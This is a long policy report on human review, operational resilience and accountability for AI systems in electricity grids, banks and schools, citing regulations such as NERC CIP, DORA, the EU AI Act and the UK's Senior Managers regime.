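Engineers can practise these judgements in a simulator. PNNL, a US national laboratory, trained staff from four utilities this way and periodically questioned them to measure how well they understood the state of the grid. A grid operator could add deliberately wrong AI proposals to such a session and count how many its engineers accept.

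A commentator at Energy Central argues that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the grid, because nobody can definitively audit a large language model or be sure they have fixed a fault in it. This argument is strong against letting a language model choose freely among switches, but weaker against software that can only pick from sequences engineers have already approved.

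### Investment decisions at Ofgem's AI Reg Lab

In July 2026 Ofgem held an "AI Reg Lab", where energy organisations and an independent panel tested real or hypothetical uses of AI in critical infrastructure investment against Ofgem's rules. A network company has months to decide whether to build a substation, so it cannot blame poor human review on a lack of time.

Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) reports that participants agreed AI should inform investment decisions while people remain accountable for them. They thought a company should not rely on an AI recommendation for a major investment if nobody can explain or challenge it. They also wanted companies to oversee both the model and the whole decision, including how staff review and approve a recommendation.

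These are participants' views, and Ofgem states that they are not its policy. They are also what a company would probably tell its regulator. The lab did not test whether people who review AI investment advice make better decisions.

### Experiments on human reviewers

People can become worse at reviewing AI advice when the AI improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs with AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI made less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one. The same could happen to loan officers, who would have less reason to keep looking for mistakes if a model's error rate fell from 4% to 1%.

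In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 banking and recruitment professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had repaid in an earlier game. About a third of the professionals worked alone, a third had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

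The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The professionals were no less likely to follow the biased AI than the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women, while those with the biased AI favoured men. Yet even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Their oversight therefore let the bias through and lost much of the benefit of the AI's predictions. The stakes were only a few euros, so people might take more care over real loans. Most of the researchers work for the European Commission, which proposed the oversight requirement.

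*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports better results from an experiment on default judgments, which courts issue against people who do not respond to a lawsuit. People working alone did worse than the AI on every legal requirement they checked. With the AI's help, they accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice.

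Evidence on whether people improve on a model's lending decisions is mixed. In a randomised experiment on car loans, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025, *Rise of the Machines*) found that the algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than the human process and had a 6.8% lower default rate. But Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *The Value of Man in AI + Man*) found that loan officers at a Chinese small-business lender added to profits on average when they had the final say over an AI's recommendation.

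These officers could gather information the model lacked, because they spent about 30 minutes in an online meeting with each applicant and could ask, for instance, what lay behind a lawsuit or whether relatives would help with repayments. Using such information was associated with extra profit of roughly 0.2 to 0.45% of the amount lent. Signs that officers were tired or distrusted the AI were associated with a loss of about 0.2 to 1.4%. Officers also did worse with borrowers from their own hometown.

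The overall gain is less certain than these patterns. *Discussion* (2026), a set of comments on the study, points out that nobody observed what would have happened under the AI's recommendations. The researchers estimated it, assuming that a borrower was equally likely to default whatever the size and terms of the loan.

### What made reviewers better

Showing reviewers the model's reasons can help them choose when to disagree. *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment on loan applications, varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. People and algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases. Seeing the rationale did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but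 it helped them spot cases where the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* describes a related experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators did best when they had both plenty of information and an explanation, and this combination also reduced gender bias.

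Explanations don't always have this effect. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) asked members of the public to judge loan applications alone, then let them see an AI's advice and explore its reasons. They still relied on the AI too much, and a more fluent chatbot made this worse. One likely reason for the different result is that Lu's evaluators were professionals who could compare the AI's reasons with what they knew about borrowers, while the public had only eleven facts about each applicant.

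Choosing which analysis a reviewer sees may help them reject wrong recommendations. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), software selected pieces of a language model's analysis to suit each decision. When a recommendation was wrong, participants gave the same wrong answer less often than people who had not seen the recommendation.

Contradictions in an AI's output could also help teachers review its marking. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a pilot near Seattle in which teachers had to sort out cases where the AI's comments did not match its grade. An AI essay marker could flag these cases automatically. If it praises an essay's argument and evidence but proposes 8 out of 20, the teacher should read that essay first.

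### One minute per decision

Suppose a bank wants people to approve every decision an AI system makes on small loans. The system makes 1,200 decisions a day, and the bank has three reviewers who each work seven hours, so they have about one minute per decision. If 4% of the decisions are wrong, there are 48 errors a day. If the reviewers catch half, 24 remain each day, or about 6,000 in a year of 250 working days.

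Reviewers also spoil some good decisions. If they wrongly change just 2% of the 1,152 correct outputs, they add 23 errors and nearly cancel out their own work. The bank might do better by sending them only the 200 riskiest decisions. Suppose these contain 30 of the 48 errors, and reviewers with six minutes per case catch 80% of them:

| | Review all 1,200 | Review the riskiest 200 |
|---|---|---|
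| Time per decision | About 1 minute | About 6 minutes |
| Errors caught | 24 of 48 | 24 of 30 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 23 | 3 |
| **Errors left at the end of the day** | **47** | **27** |

This works only if the bank can predict which decisions are risky. Errors that the system makes with full confidence will mostly be among the other 1,000, so reviewers should also check a random sample of those.

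Time pressure affects some applicants more than others. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion*, studied about 146,000 loan applications that officers at a large Chinese bank reviewed without AI. When workloads rose, officers became quicker to reject applicants of low socioeconomic status and quicker to accept those of very high status. In a 2022 draft, Huang and colleagues estimated that review time for disadvantaged applicants halved and their approval rate fell by about 40%. Even the applicants who got the least attention normally had a median review of about 12 minutes. At that pace, the bank with 1,200 decisions a day would need 35 reviewers instead of three.

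The assumption that reviewers catch half of the errors matters a great deal, and few institutions know their own figure. They can measure it by adding old cases that contain known errors to the daily queue, much as airports show baggage screeners fake images of weapons. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. The bank has to remove the planted cases before they affect a customer.

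Agents make the shortage of time worse. If an agent takes ten steps per case, the same three reviewers have six seconds for each step. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that firms at Bank of England roundtables in February thought agents were straining the idea of a human in the loop, and wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and guardrails. The firms would save money this way, but the short time per step supports their view. Some members of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, are already experimenting with AI that oversees other AI. The overseeing AI could check every step, but it may miss the same errors as the first system, so a bank should test it with planted errors too.

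### Reviewers who only absorb blame

Critics of human review often object that a nominal reviewer protects the institution more than the public. A bank, for example, can tell a refused applicant that a person checked the decision. If the decision later proves wrong, the bank can blame the loan officer who approved it in one minute. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An expert in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

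Human involvement can also make advice more persuasive without making it better. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, a field experiment at a large European savings bank, compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice over which a human banker had the final say. Customers followed the second kind more, largely because a person was involved rather than because they thought the advice was better. They gained from following it because it was sound, but the same trust would have cost them money if the advice had been bad and nobody had properly checked it.

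The case for human review is strongest when the reviewer can learn something the system cannot, as the Chinese loan officers did in their 30-minute meetings. *Better Together* also links human oversight to accountability and empathy, which a refused applicant may value even if the decision stays the same. A one-minute check is unlikely to provide new information, accountability or empathy.

Reviewers also need real power to override the AI. In follow-up interviews, the professionals studied by Gaudeul and colleagues saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer advice on when to override the AI. At the Chinese lender, Chen and colleagues found that officers added less value when they lagged behind their colleagues in the number of loans approved. A formal right to override has little effect if a reviewer's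 bonus depends on not using it. When the lender began to judge officers on loan quality as well, the effect of lagging behind weakened, but the losses linked to tiredness and distrust of the AI grew.

If a bank cannot afford to review every decision properly, it should admit that the decisions are automatic and assign its reviewers to appeals, risky cases and random samples. In the EU, this would also make it harder for the bank to argue that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't apply to a refusal because a reviewer spent a minute approving it.

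## Keeping essential services running when AI fails

Reviewers miss some errors, and software sometimes stops working, so an institution needs a way to carry on without its AI. In *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*, Geller (2026) describes a similar change in American policy on critical infrastructure, which has shifted in recent years from preventing cyberattacks towards recovering from them. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, advises American infrastructure companies.

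### Why a control room differs from an office

Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as substations and pipelines. Its mistakes can be harder to undo than those of an office program, which staff can often fix by restoring yesterday's file. A wrong command to a substation may burn out a transformer, and restarting the software won't repair it.

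Delays also matter more. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that must adjust a battery within one second but receives its data after five. Tolerances are narrow too. The American grid runs at 60 hertz, and a drop of 0.2 hertz, or about 0.3%, is a major event, but general-purpose software could easily treat it as noise.

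Grid equipment often stays in service for decades, while a vendor may replace an AI model within a year. Many old controllers cannot encrypt their messages or keep detailed logs, and an operator cannot shut down a busy substation to install every software patch.

### The four principles of the CISA guidance

The fullest official advice on this subject is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA wrote it with eight other security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Following it is voluntary. The principles are:

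1. Understand AI. Staff should know how it fails and keep the skills to run equipment without it. They can practise checking its output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading.
2. Consider whether AI belongs in the operational setting at all. An established tool may do the job. If the operator does use AI, it should preferably send data out to the AI system instead of giving that system lasting access to the control network.
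3. Establish governance and assurance. The operator should assign roles, test the system away from live equipment first, and set thresholds at which the process reverts to a non-AI method.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices. The operator should monitor inputs and outputs, log the AI's actions under an identity of their own, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI.

The agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They consider it an open question whether explanation tools are good enough for operational technology.

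In *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, Wills advises plants to establish whether a tool only makes recommendations or can also influence the controls, since tools that only recommend generally carry less risk. This is a sensible place to start, but it has limits, because an engineer with five minutes to decide may well do what the switching adviser proposes, even though the adviser controls nothing.

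### One failure of the switching adviser

Suppose the meter on a power line freezes at 4 pm, when the line is carrying 50 megawatts. By 6 pm the line is carrying 75. A neighbouring line then fails, and the adviser proposes moving 30 megawatts onto the first line, which has a limit of 90. The adviser calculates a load of 80 megawatts from the frozen reading, but the true load would be 105.

The failure starts with a bad input, and no American rule sets an accuracy standard for this kind of tool. In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act will require the vendor to make the adviser handle faulty inputs, for example by rejecting a reading that has not changed for two hours. Other bad inputs are harder to detect. In February 2026 an Ofgem AI Reg Lab examined a generative AI tool that would fill gaps in old records of infrastructure equipment. Participants warned that invented data could introduce safety-critical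 errors, and wanted users to be able to tell the AI's inferences from authoritative records. If such a tool had supplied the line's 90-megawatt limit and been wrong, even perfect meters would not have revealed the error.

The next step is to detect the failure. NERC's operating standards require transmission operators to assess the state of their system at least every 30 minutes, whether or not they use AI. An engineer might notice a fault because the meter at the other end of the line gives a different reading. Automatic monitoring can help, but its false alarms can make real ones easy to miss. If a monitor checks 10,000 readings a day, catches all five bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about one alarm in 21 is real. CISA therefore advises operators to compare how often false alarms and real faults occur.

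In this case nobody notices, and the engineer approves the switching. A few minutes later, automatic protection disconnects the overloaded line, and customers using 105 megawatts lose power.

To contain the failure, the operator should stop using the AI adviser in every control room that has it, and save the readings and logs before anyone restarts anything. NERC's cybersecurity standards require a response plan for cyber incidents, which they define as malicious or suspicious events. A frozen meter qualifies only if someone suspects an attack, and in the first hour the operator may not know whether the cause is a fault or an attack. In the EU, the grid operator's duty as a deployer to suspend a risky system will apply in both cases.

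Engineers then restore supply by hand. NERC requires large control centres to have backup arrangements that can take over within two hours, but this rule covers loss of the centre's functions, not of a single advisory tool. The main danger is that engineers who have relied on the adviser for years are slow without it. Regular drills with the adviser turned off would show how much slower they are. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within hours, largely by operating switches by hand, which is a reason to keep manual methods.

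Recovery takes longer than repairing the meter. The standards require recovery plans for the more important control systems, and these plans usually involve restoring software from a backup. That would not help here because the software was never broken. If an attacker had corrupted the adviser's training data, every backup made since could contain the same fault. The operator should replay that evening's readings, check the adviser's other proposals since 4 pm and run it silently for a while before engineers rely on it again.

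Finally, the operator may have to report the failure. The US Department of Energy requires a report within an hour of an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts for 15 minutes. It also requires reports of power cuts that affect more than 50,000 customers for an hour or longer. A cut of 105 megawatts that engineers fix in 40 minutes may therefore produce no federal report.

### How the NERC standards reach AI

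NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the mandatory cybersecurity rules for the North American grid. Most were written before generative AI, but they apply to equipment based on what would happen if it failed, so they can cover an AI tool without a rule specific to AI. The central test is whether losing or misusing a computer would harm the bulk grid within 15 minutes. If an AI tool meets that test, the operator must control access to it, record its configuration and manage changes.

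The standards sort systems into high, medium and low impact. Large control centres are mostly in the high tier, major substations and power plants are in the medium tier, and everything else on the bulk grid is in the low tier, which has far fewer requirements. The standards generally do not cover local distribution networks. Advisory software used to restore power to city streets may therefore be exempt from rules that would apply to the same software on a long-distance line.

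Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector. They add that many smaller utilities have moved quickly to cloud technology, and probably to AI, because regulators watch them less closely. If so, the first utilities to use AI will often be those with the weakest rules and the fewest people to check it.

Even in the stricter tiers, the rules on change fit AI badly. An operator must keep a baseline for each system, listing items such as software versions and security patches. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* notes that a vendor's model update can alter a tool's behaviour without changing the baseline. The firm's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* reports that FERC staff, reviewing audits from 2026, found AI tools among the areas where capability had outgrown existing reviews. Ampyx Cyber is a consultancy with a commercial interest in the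 subject, but its argument about the baseline is sound. An operator can close much of this gap by running the same 50 test faults through the AI adviser every month and treating any changed answer as a change to the system.

### The 2026 roadmap and federal orders

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) concludes that most of the operational technology behind the grid is now outside the medium and high tiers. Each small wind or solar site matters little, but an attacker who took over hundreds at once could destabilise the grid.

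NERC also scored 22 security risks and ranked attacks on AI tools 21st, ahead of only the slowness of regulation. Its example was a poisoned dataset that makes automatic voltage controls swing back and forth until customers lose power. The low rank offers little reassurance, because NERC gives any risk without a precedent a low score for likelihood and treats the scores as rough categories. The AI entry also covered only deliberate attacks, not tools that fail by themselves, like the switching adviser. NERC matched only one of 16 types of security control to the AI risk, which was better playbooks for responding to incidents.

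None of the roadmap's recommendations is specific to AI. The most urgent are multi-factor login for remote access to low-impact systems and encryption of data that travels over public networks. Both would still help, since an attacker who can alter the adviser's sensor data can distort its advice without attacking the adviser itself.

In March 2026, FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved new duties for low-impact systems. The 1,673 American companies affected must authenticate remote users, protect login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. Two members of the public objected that companies would have to detect an intruder but not respond within any set time. FERC replied that companies must already have response plans, and it encouraged NERC to recommend timelines in guidance. The objection has some force, because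 a plan with no deadline can leave an intruder in a system for weeks.

In Order No. 919, FERC (2026) approved 11 revised standards that let companies run control software on virtual machines, which share physical hardware. NERC had also proposed letting a company skip certain requirements that its system could not meet and choose an alternative protection itself. FERC accepted this exception but ordered NERC to write criteria for it and make companies report its use. The exception could matter for AI if a company argues that a vendor's closed system cannot produce the required logs. The revised standards become mandatory in July 2028, though companies may adopt them earlier.

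### Electricity and nuclear power in Europe

In the EU, the NIS2 Directive requires electricity companies to manage cyber risks, plan for continuity and report significant incidents. It covers failures as well as attacks, so a frozen meter that caused a serious power cut could count as a significant incident. A separate network code on cybersecurity, in force since 2024, adds risk assessments and controls for companies that matter to cross-border electricity flows. The United Kingdom has had its own regulations since 2018, which Ofgem and the energy department enforce in Great Britain.

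Nuclear regulators have said less about AI, and mostly in general terms. In joint principles published in September 2024, regulators in Britain, Canada and the United States advised weighing how independently an AI system acts against how its failure could affect safety.

### Resilience in banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers a bank's technology whether or not that technology uses AI. A bank must classify each incident by criteria such as how many customers it affects, how long the disruption lasts and how much it costs. An incident is "major" if it affects critical services and either involves a malicious intrusion or passes at least two thresholds.

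Suppose the credit model goes down for three hours and 12% of the bank's loan customers cannot get a decision. This passes the thresholds of two hours and 10% of customers, so the incident is major if the bank counts lending as a critical service. Now suppose the model gives wrong scores for three weeks without any downtime. This could easily harm more people, but it is doubtful whether ordinary model error even counts as an incident, because DORA's definition requires an event that compromises the security of the bank's systems.

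DORA also requires most firms to test the systems behind their critical functions every year. Firms that supervisors select must also let testers imitate real attackers on their live systems at least every three years. Turning off the AI for a day to see whether staff can cope would be a useful addition. British rules already go some way towards this, as banks have had to show since March 2025 that they can keep important services within a maximum level of disruption, whatever the cause.

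Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, and that American regulators are asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The report relies on unnamed sources.

### Many firms, one model

A bank can cope with losing its AI more easily when other banks still have theirs. If twenty banks use the same company's language model to screen payments and it goes down, all twenty lose it at once. Each may have a backup vendor, but if they share the same one, it may not have enough computing capacity to take on all twenty at the same time. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, including some at banks. Although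 this was not an AI failure, a fault in a shared model could spread in the same way.

Shared mistakes are harder to see than shared outages. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of reliable applicants. If their errors are independent, almost no reliable applicant is refused by all ten. If all ten use the same model and data, the same 5% cannot borrow from any of them. Each lender would measure a 5% error rate in its own validation in both cases, so only someone who compares the lenders can detect the difference. In markets, trading models that learned from similar data could likewise all sell at once.

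The risk that one AI model could cause several banks to fail together is a good reason for supervisors to map which models banks share. There seems to be no public case of this happening, so any estimate of its likelihood is guesswork.

### Schools

When an AI system fails, a school's teachers can usually do the work instead, but they need time. If an AI essay marker fails just before grades are due, teachers would need 50 hours to mark 300 essays at ten minutes each. The school should keep copies of the essays outside the AI system and set a date by which teachers will start marking if it is still down. Ofqual's conditions require exam boards in England to have contingency plans and to tell the regulator about incidents that could harm students.

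Leaks of pupils' data are the more familiar danger. In December 2024 an intruder used a stolen login to copy the records of tens of millions of people from PowerSchool, a widely used American pupil-records system. European schools must normally report a breach within 72 hours. FERPA sets no such deadline, so American schools rely on state law and their contracts.

### Reporting deadlines

| Rule | What triggers a report | First deadline | Later reports |
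|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP | Successful cyberattack on a high- or medium-impact system | 1 hour after the company identifies it as reportable | Updates within 7 days of new information |
| US bank rule | Computer incident that seriously disrupts a bank | 36 hours after the bank identifies it as such | None set |
| DORA | Major technology incident | 4 hours after classification, and at most 24 hours after discovery | 72 hours after the first report, then a month |
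| NIS2 | Significant incident | 24 hours after discovery | 72 hours after discovery, then a month |
| EU electricity code | Reportable cyberattack | 4 hours after the company learns it is reportable | Varies |
| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after discovery | As facts emerge |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days after discovery | Full report if the first was incomplete |

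Article 73 is the only rule in the table written for AI. It requires the provider to report to the market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and a serious incident. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it falls to 10 days if someone has died and to two days for a widespread infringement or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

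If the switching adviser causes a power cut and engineers restore power the same evening, the vendor can argue that the disruption was not "irreversible", so the two-day limit does not apply or there was no serious incident at all. The grid operator's report under NIS2 may then be the only one. The essay marker could trigger the 15-day limit if it systematically marked down disabled pupils. Under Article 73, a bank that already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law would report only breaches of fundamental rights.

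The Digital Omnibus left the start date of Article 73 unchanged, as it did with Article 86, but Article 73 probably has little effect on stand-alone systems before December 2027.

### Failures on the public record

Public records of AI failures in these sectors are limited. In one of the clearest cases, automated scoring gave wrong marks to about 1,400 essays in Massachusetts's state tests in 2025. The error was discovered after a teacher read pupils' essays and saw that the scores did not match them.

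There appears to be no public case of a blackout caused by a modern AI tool, but older software has failed in much the same way as the switching adviser. Before the August 2003 blackout, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, a regional coordinator's grid-analysis program had the wrong status for a power line. An analyst corrected the data but forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on. Meanwhile, an Ohio utility's alarm software stopped without warning, and the utility's operators did not realise for more than an hour.

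Conventional trading software cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing new code from the servers where it was working properly, which increased the losses. A bank that plans to return to an older model should rehearse the switch, because a mistake in going back can make the failure worse.

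Recent reports about AI and banks mostly concern attacks. Anand and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's finding that a hacker probably used AI agents to attack South Korean banks. Less noticeable failures, such as a credit model that makes errors for three weeks, may never become public, because existing rules mostly require reports of outages, intrusions and lost data.

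## Assigning responsibility within the institution

If the credit model makes errors for three weeks, the law holds the bank responsible, but the bank depends on its staff to notice them. An institution therefore has to assign each duty described so far to someone with the time, information and authority to carry it out.

### From the board to the model's owner

In a large bank, the board usually approves a policy and a limit on the risk it will accept. It might let models with overdue validation handle no more than 5% of new lending. An executive, often the chief risk officer, answers to the board for keeping within the limit. Each model has an owner. The head of consumer lending, for example, owns the credit model. A risk department outside the lending business checks the owner's work, and internal audit checks the work of both.

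American guidance has become less specific about who is responsible at the top of a bank. SR 11-7 put the board and senior management in charge of a bank's whole approach to model risk. In the governance section of SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies give the board no particular task. They do advise banks to specify who is responsible for each key activity, from development to monitoring, and to watch for conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who validate them.

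### Three lines of defence for the credit model

Banks call this division of work the three lines of defence: the people who run an activity, the people who oversee its risk, and internal audit.

| Line | Who | Job | Power to stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Head of consumer lending, with the developers | Use the model only for its approved purpose, watch its results and fix faults | Can stop it at any time, but loses business by doing so |
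| Second | Validators and compliance staff, under the chief risk officer | Validate the model, test it for bias and challenge its risk level | Should be able to suspend it over the owner's objection |
| Third | Internal audit, which reports to the board's audit committee | Check whether the other two lines do their work properly | Normally none, but can take the matter to the board |

SR 11-7 advised banks to give their control staff authority to restrict a model's use. SR 26-2 does not specify who may stop a model, so a bank should do so in its own policy.

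Suppose twice as many of a bank's new borrowers as expected miss an early payment. The validators want to suspend the lending model. The head of consumer lending wants two more weeks of data, because each day without the model costs the bank $30,000 in profit. If the two sides have to agree, the model keeps running while they argue. It would be safer if the head of validation could suspend the model at once and only a committee under the chief risk officer could restart it. The bank also needs a replacement, such as its previous scorecard, or the head of validation may hesitate to suspend the model.

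The three lines can also make each group less careful because it relies on the others. The lending department may assume that the validators would have found any fault, while the validators trust the developers' data and the auditors check only that a validation report exists. In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the system had given banks a misplaced sense of security before the financial crisis. The commission wanted senior bankers to be personally responsible for specific parts of the business.

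### Named managers in British finance

The result was the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. To penalise a manager under the main duty, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) must show that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement
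2. the manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time
3. the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing

Separate conduct rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively.

No senior manager function exists specifically for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the heads of operations and risk in many firms, but it doubts that a manager in charge of loan applications could escape responsibility by saying that those executives are responsible. For the credit model, one executive might therefore have to answer for failures in the lending decisions, another for failures in the computer systems and a third for failures in the risk controls.

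Addleshaw Goddard infers from earlier cases about computer systems that reasonable steps include examining a tool's purpose, what it depends on, how staff tested it and how well it performs. It also describes a harder case, in which a manager approves an AI tool after a successful pilot, despite advice that it may occasionally behave unexpectedly. Decisions that took a month now take two days, and 95% of customers get the same result as before, but the other 5% suffer serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable.

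The manager's responsibility should depend largely on what they did after the launch. If 5% of the tool's decisions were bad, staff who checked 100 at random in the first week, and could recognise a bad one, would have had less than a 1% chance of finding none. A manager who ordered such a check and stopped the tool has a good defence, but one who looked only at processing times does not, because the failures were easy to find.

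### What the FCA said in 2026

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need. In July the FCA published the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance led by Sheldon Mills. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026), the review concluded that the regime was robust where AI supports human decisions, but that greater autonomy could make it harder to identify who was responsible. Respondents did not want new AI-specific rules, but the meaning of "reasonable steps" remained unsettled, as CMS's *The Mills Review* notes.

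On 19 October the FCA followed with examples of good and poor practice. They cover the treatment of consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the publication did little to clarify what the regulator expects. On 24 November the FCA added a statement on AI agents, reminding firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, as reported in Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

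A manager cannot pass responsibility to an AI agent, but it is less clear how much checking is enough. A fixed checklist would quickly go out of date, so the FCA could instead publish how it would judge a case such as a tool that fails 5% of customers. That would help managers more than another reminder that they are accountable.

The UK government is meanwhile loosening the wider regime. A bill before Parliament would remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements from statute, and in July Simmons & Simmons expected it to become law by the end of the year (*SMCR+ View*, 2026). The Treasury says the reforms will keep strong standards of accountability (*Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*).

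### Company responsibility in energy

British energy companies have no equivalent regime for AI. Ofgem considers its existing rules adequate, including licence conditions on treating customers fairly and on operational capability. Its guidance of May 2026 adds good practice on governance, which each company should apply in proportion to the risk:

- The board is accountable for the use of AI and has ultimate oversight, though it delegates the work. It may need training or new members with expertise in AI.
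- The board and managers receive regular information, such as trends in AI risk, performance figures and the results of audits.
- Someone independent challenges the company's decisions.
- Each project has an agreed justification, control over changes, regular reviews and minutes of meetings.

Small companies can use less formal arrangements. Ofgem argues that prescriptive rules would have to account for every eventuality, which is very difficult when AI changes so fast. This is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but a weak one for not requiring a named executive, since a company can name one whatever technology it uses.

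For cybersecurity, NERC already requires each American grid operator to name a "CIP Senior Manager" with overall authority over compliance with the standards, and to document what that person delegates, but the penalties still fall on the company. The EU's NIS2 Directive applies more directly to individuals. Boards must approve and oversee cybersecurity measures, and if an important electricity company ignores orders to correct its failings, authorities can seek a temporary ban on its chief executive. Because both rules address cybersecurity, neither would help much if the switching adviser were secure but gave inaccurate advice.

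### Divided responsibility in schools

In England, the Department for Education issues national guidance on AI and Ofqual regulates the exam boards. An academy trust or governing body oversees the school, the head teacher decides how staff use the AI essay marker, and a teacher makes the final decision on each mark. Under the exam boards' joint rules, AI cannot be the sole marker of coursework that counts towards a qualification. In the United States, state education departments, elected school boards, superintendents, schools and teachers divide these responsibilities in a similar way.

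Each level can easily assume that another has checked the software. The teacher may think the head teacher vetted it, while the head teacher relies on the district and the district on the vendor.

Schools can assign each task to the level of the school system that has the information and power to do it. Suppose essay-marking software gives pupils with dyslexia one mark too few. A teacher with 30 essays, three of them by pupils with dyslexia, will probably not see the pattern. A district with 10,000 essays can find it and can suspend the software everywhere. The district should therefore be responsible for testing the software and managing the contract, and the teacher should be responsible for reading each essay and correcting obviously wrong marks. Otherwise, the teacher may get the blame for a fault that only the district could have found.

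### The remaining deployer duties in Article 26

From December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will give deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems several duties besides oversight, monitoring and logs. They must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control the data
- tell workers and their representatives before making staff subject to a high-risk system at work
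- register their use of most Annex III systems in the EU database, if they are public authorities
- use the provider's information for any data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires
- tell people when an Annex III system makes decisions about them or helps to make them
- cooperate with the authorities

The Act places these duties on the organisation. It requires deployers to choose suitable people for human oversight, but not to name an executive responsible for the other duties. A state school could therefore miss a duty because nobody thought it was theirs. The head teacher might assume that the ministry registers the essay-marking system and that the vendor tells pupils about it. An inventory with a named person beside each duty would prevent this with very little effort.

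### Singapore's guidelines for financial institutions

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management. The draft applies to all financial institutions, in proportion to their size and use of AI. Unlike SR 26-2, it covers generative AI and agents.

The draft guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) make the board and senior management responsible for governing AI risk. An institution would have to identify where it uses AI, keep an inventory, and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. It would then apply controls from development to retirement, including fairness tests, human oversight and monitoring. MAS proposed a 12-month transition period after it issues the final guidelines, which may differ in detail from the draft.

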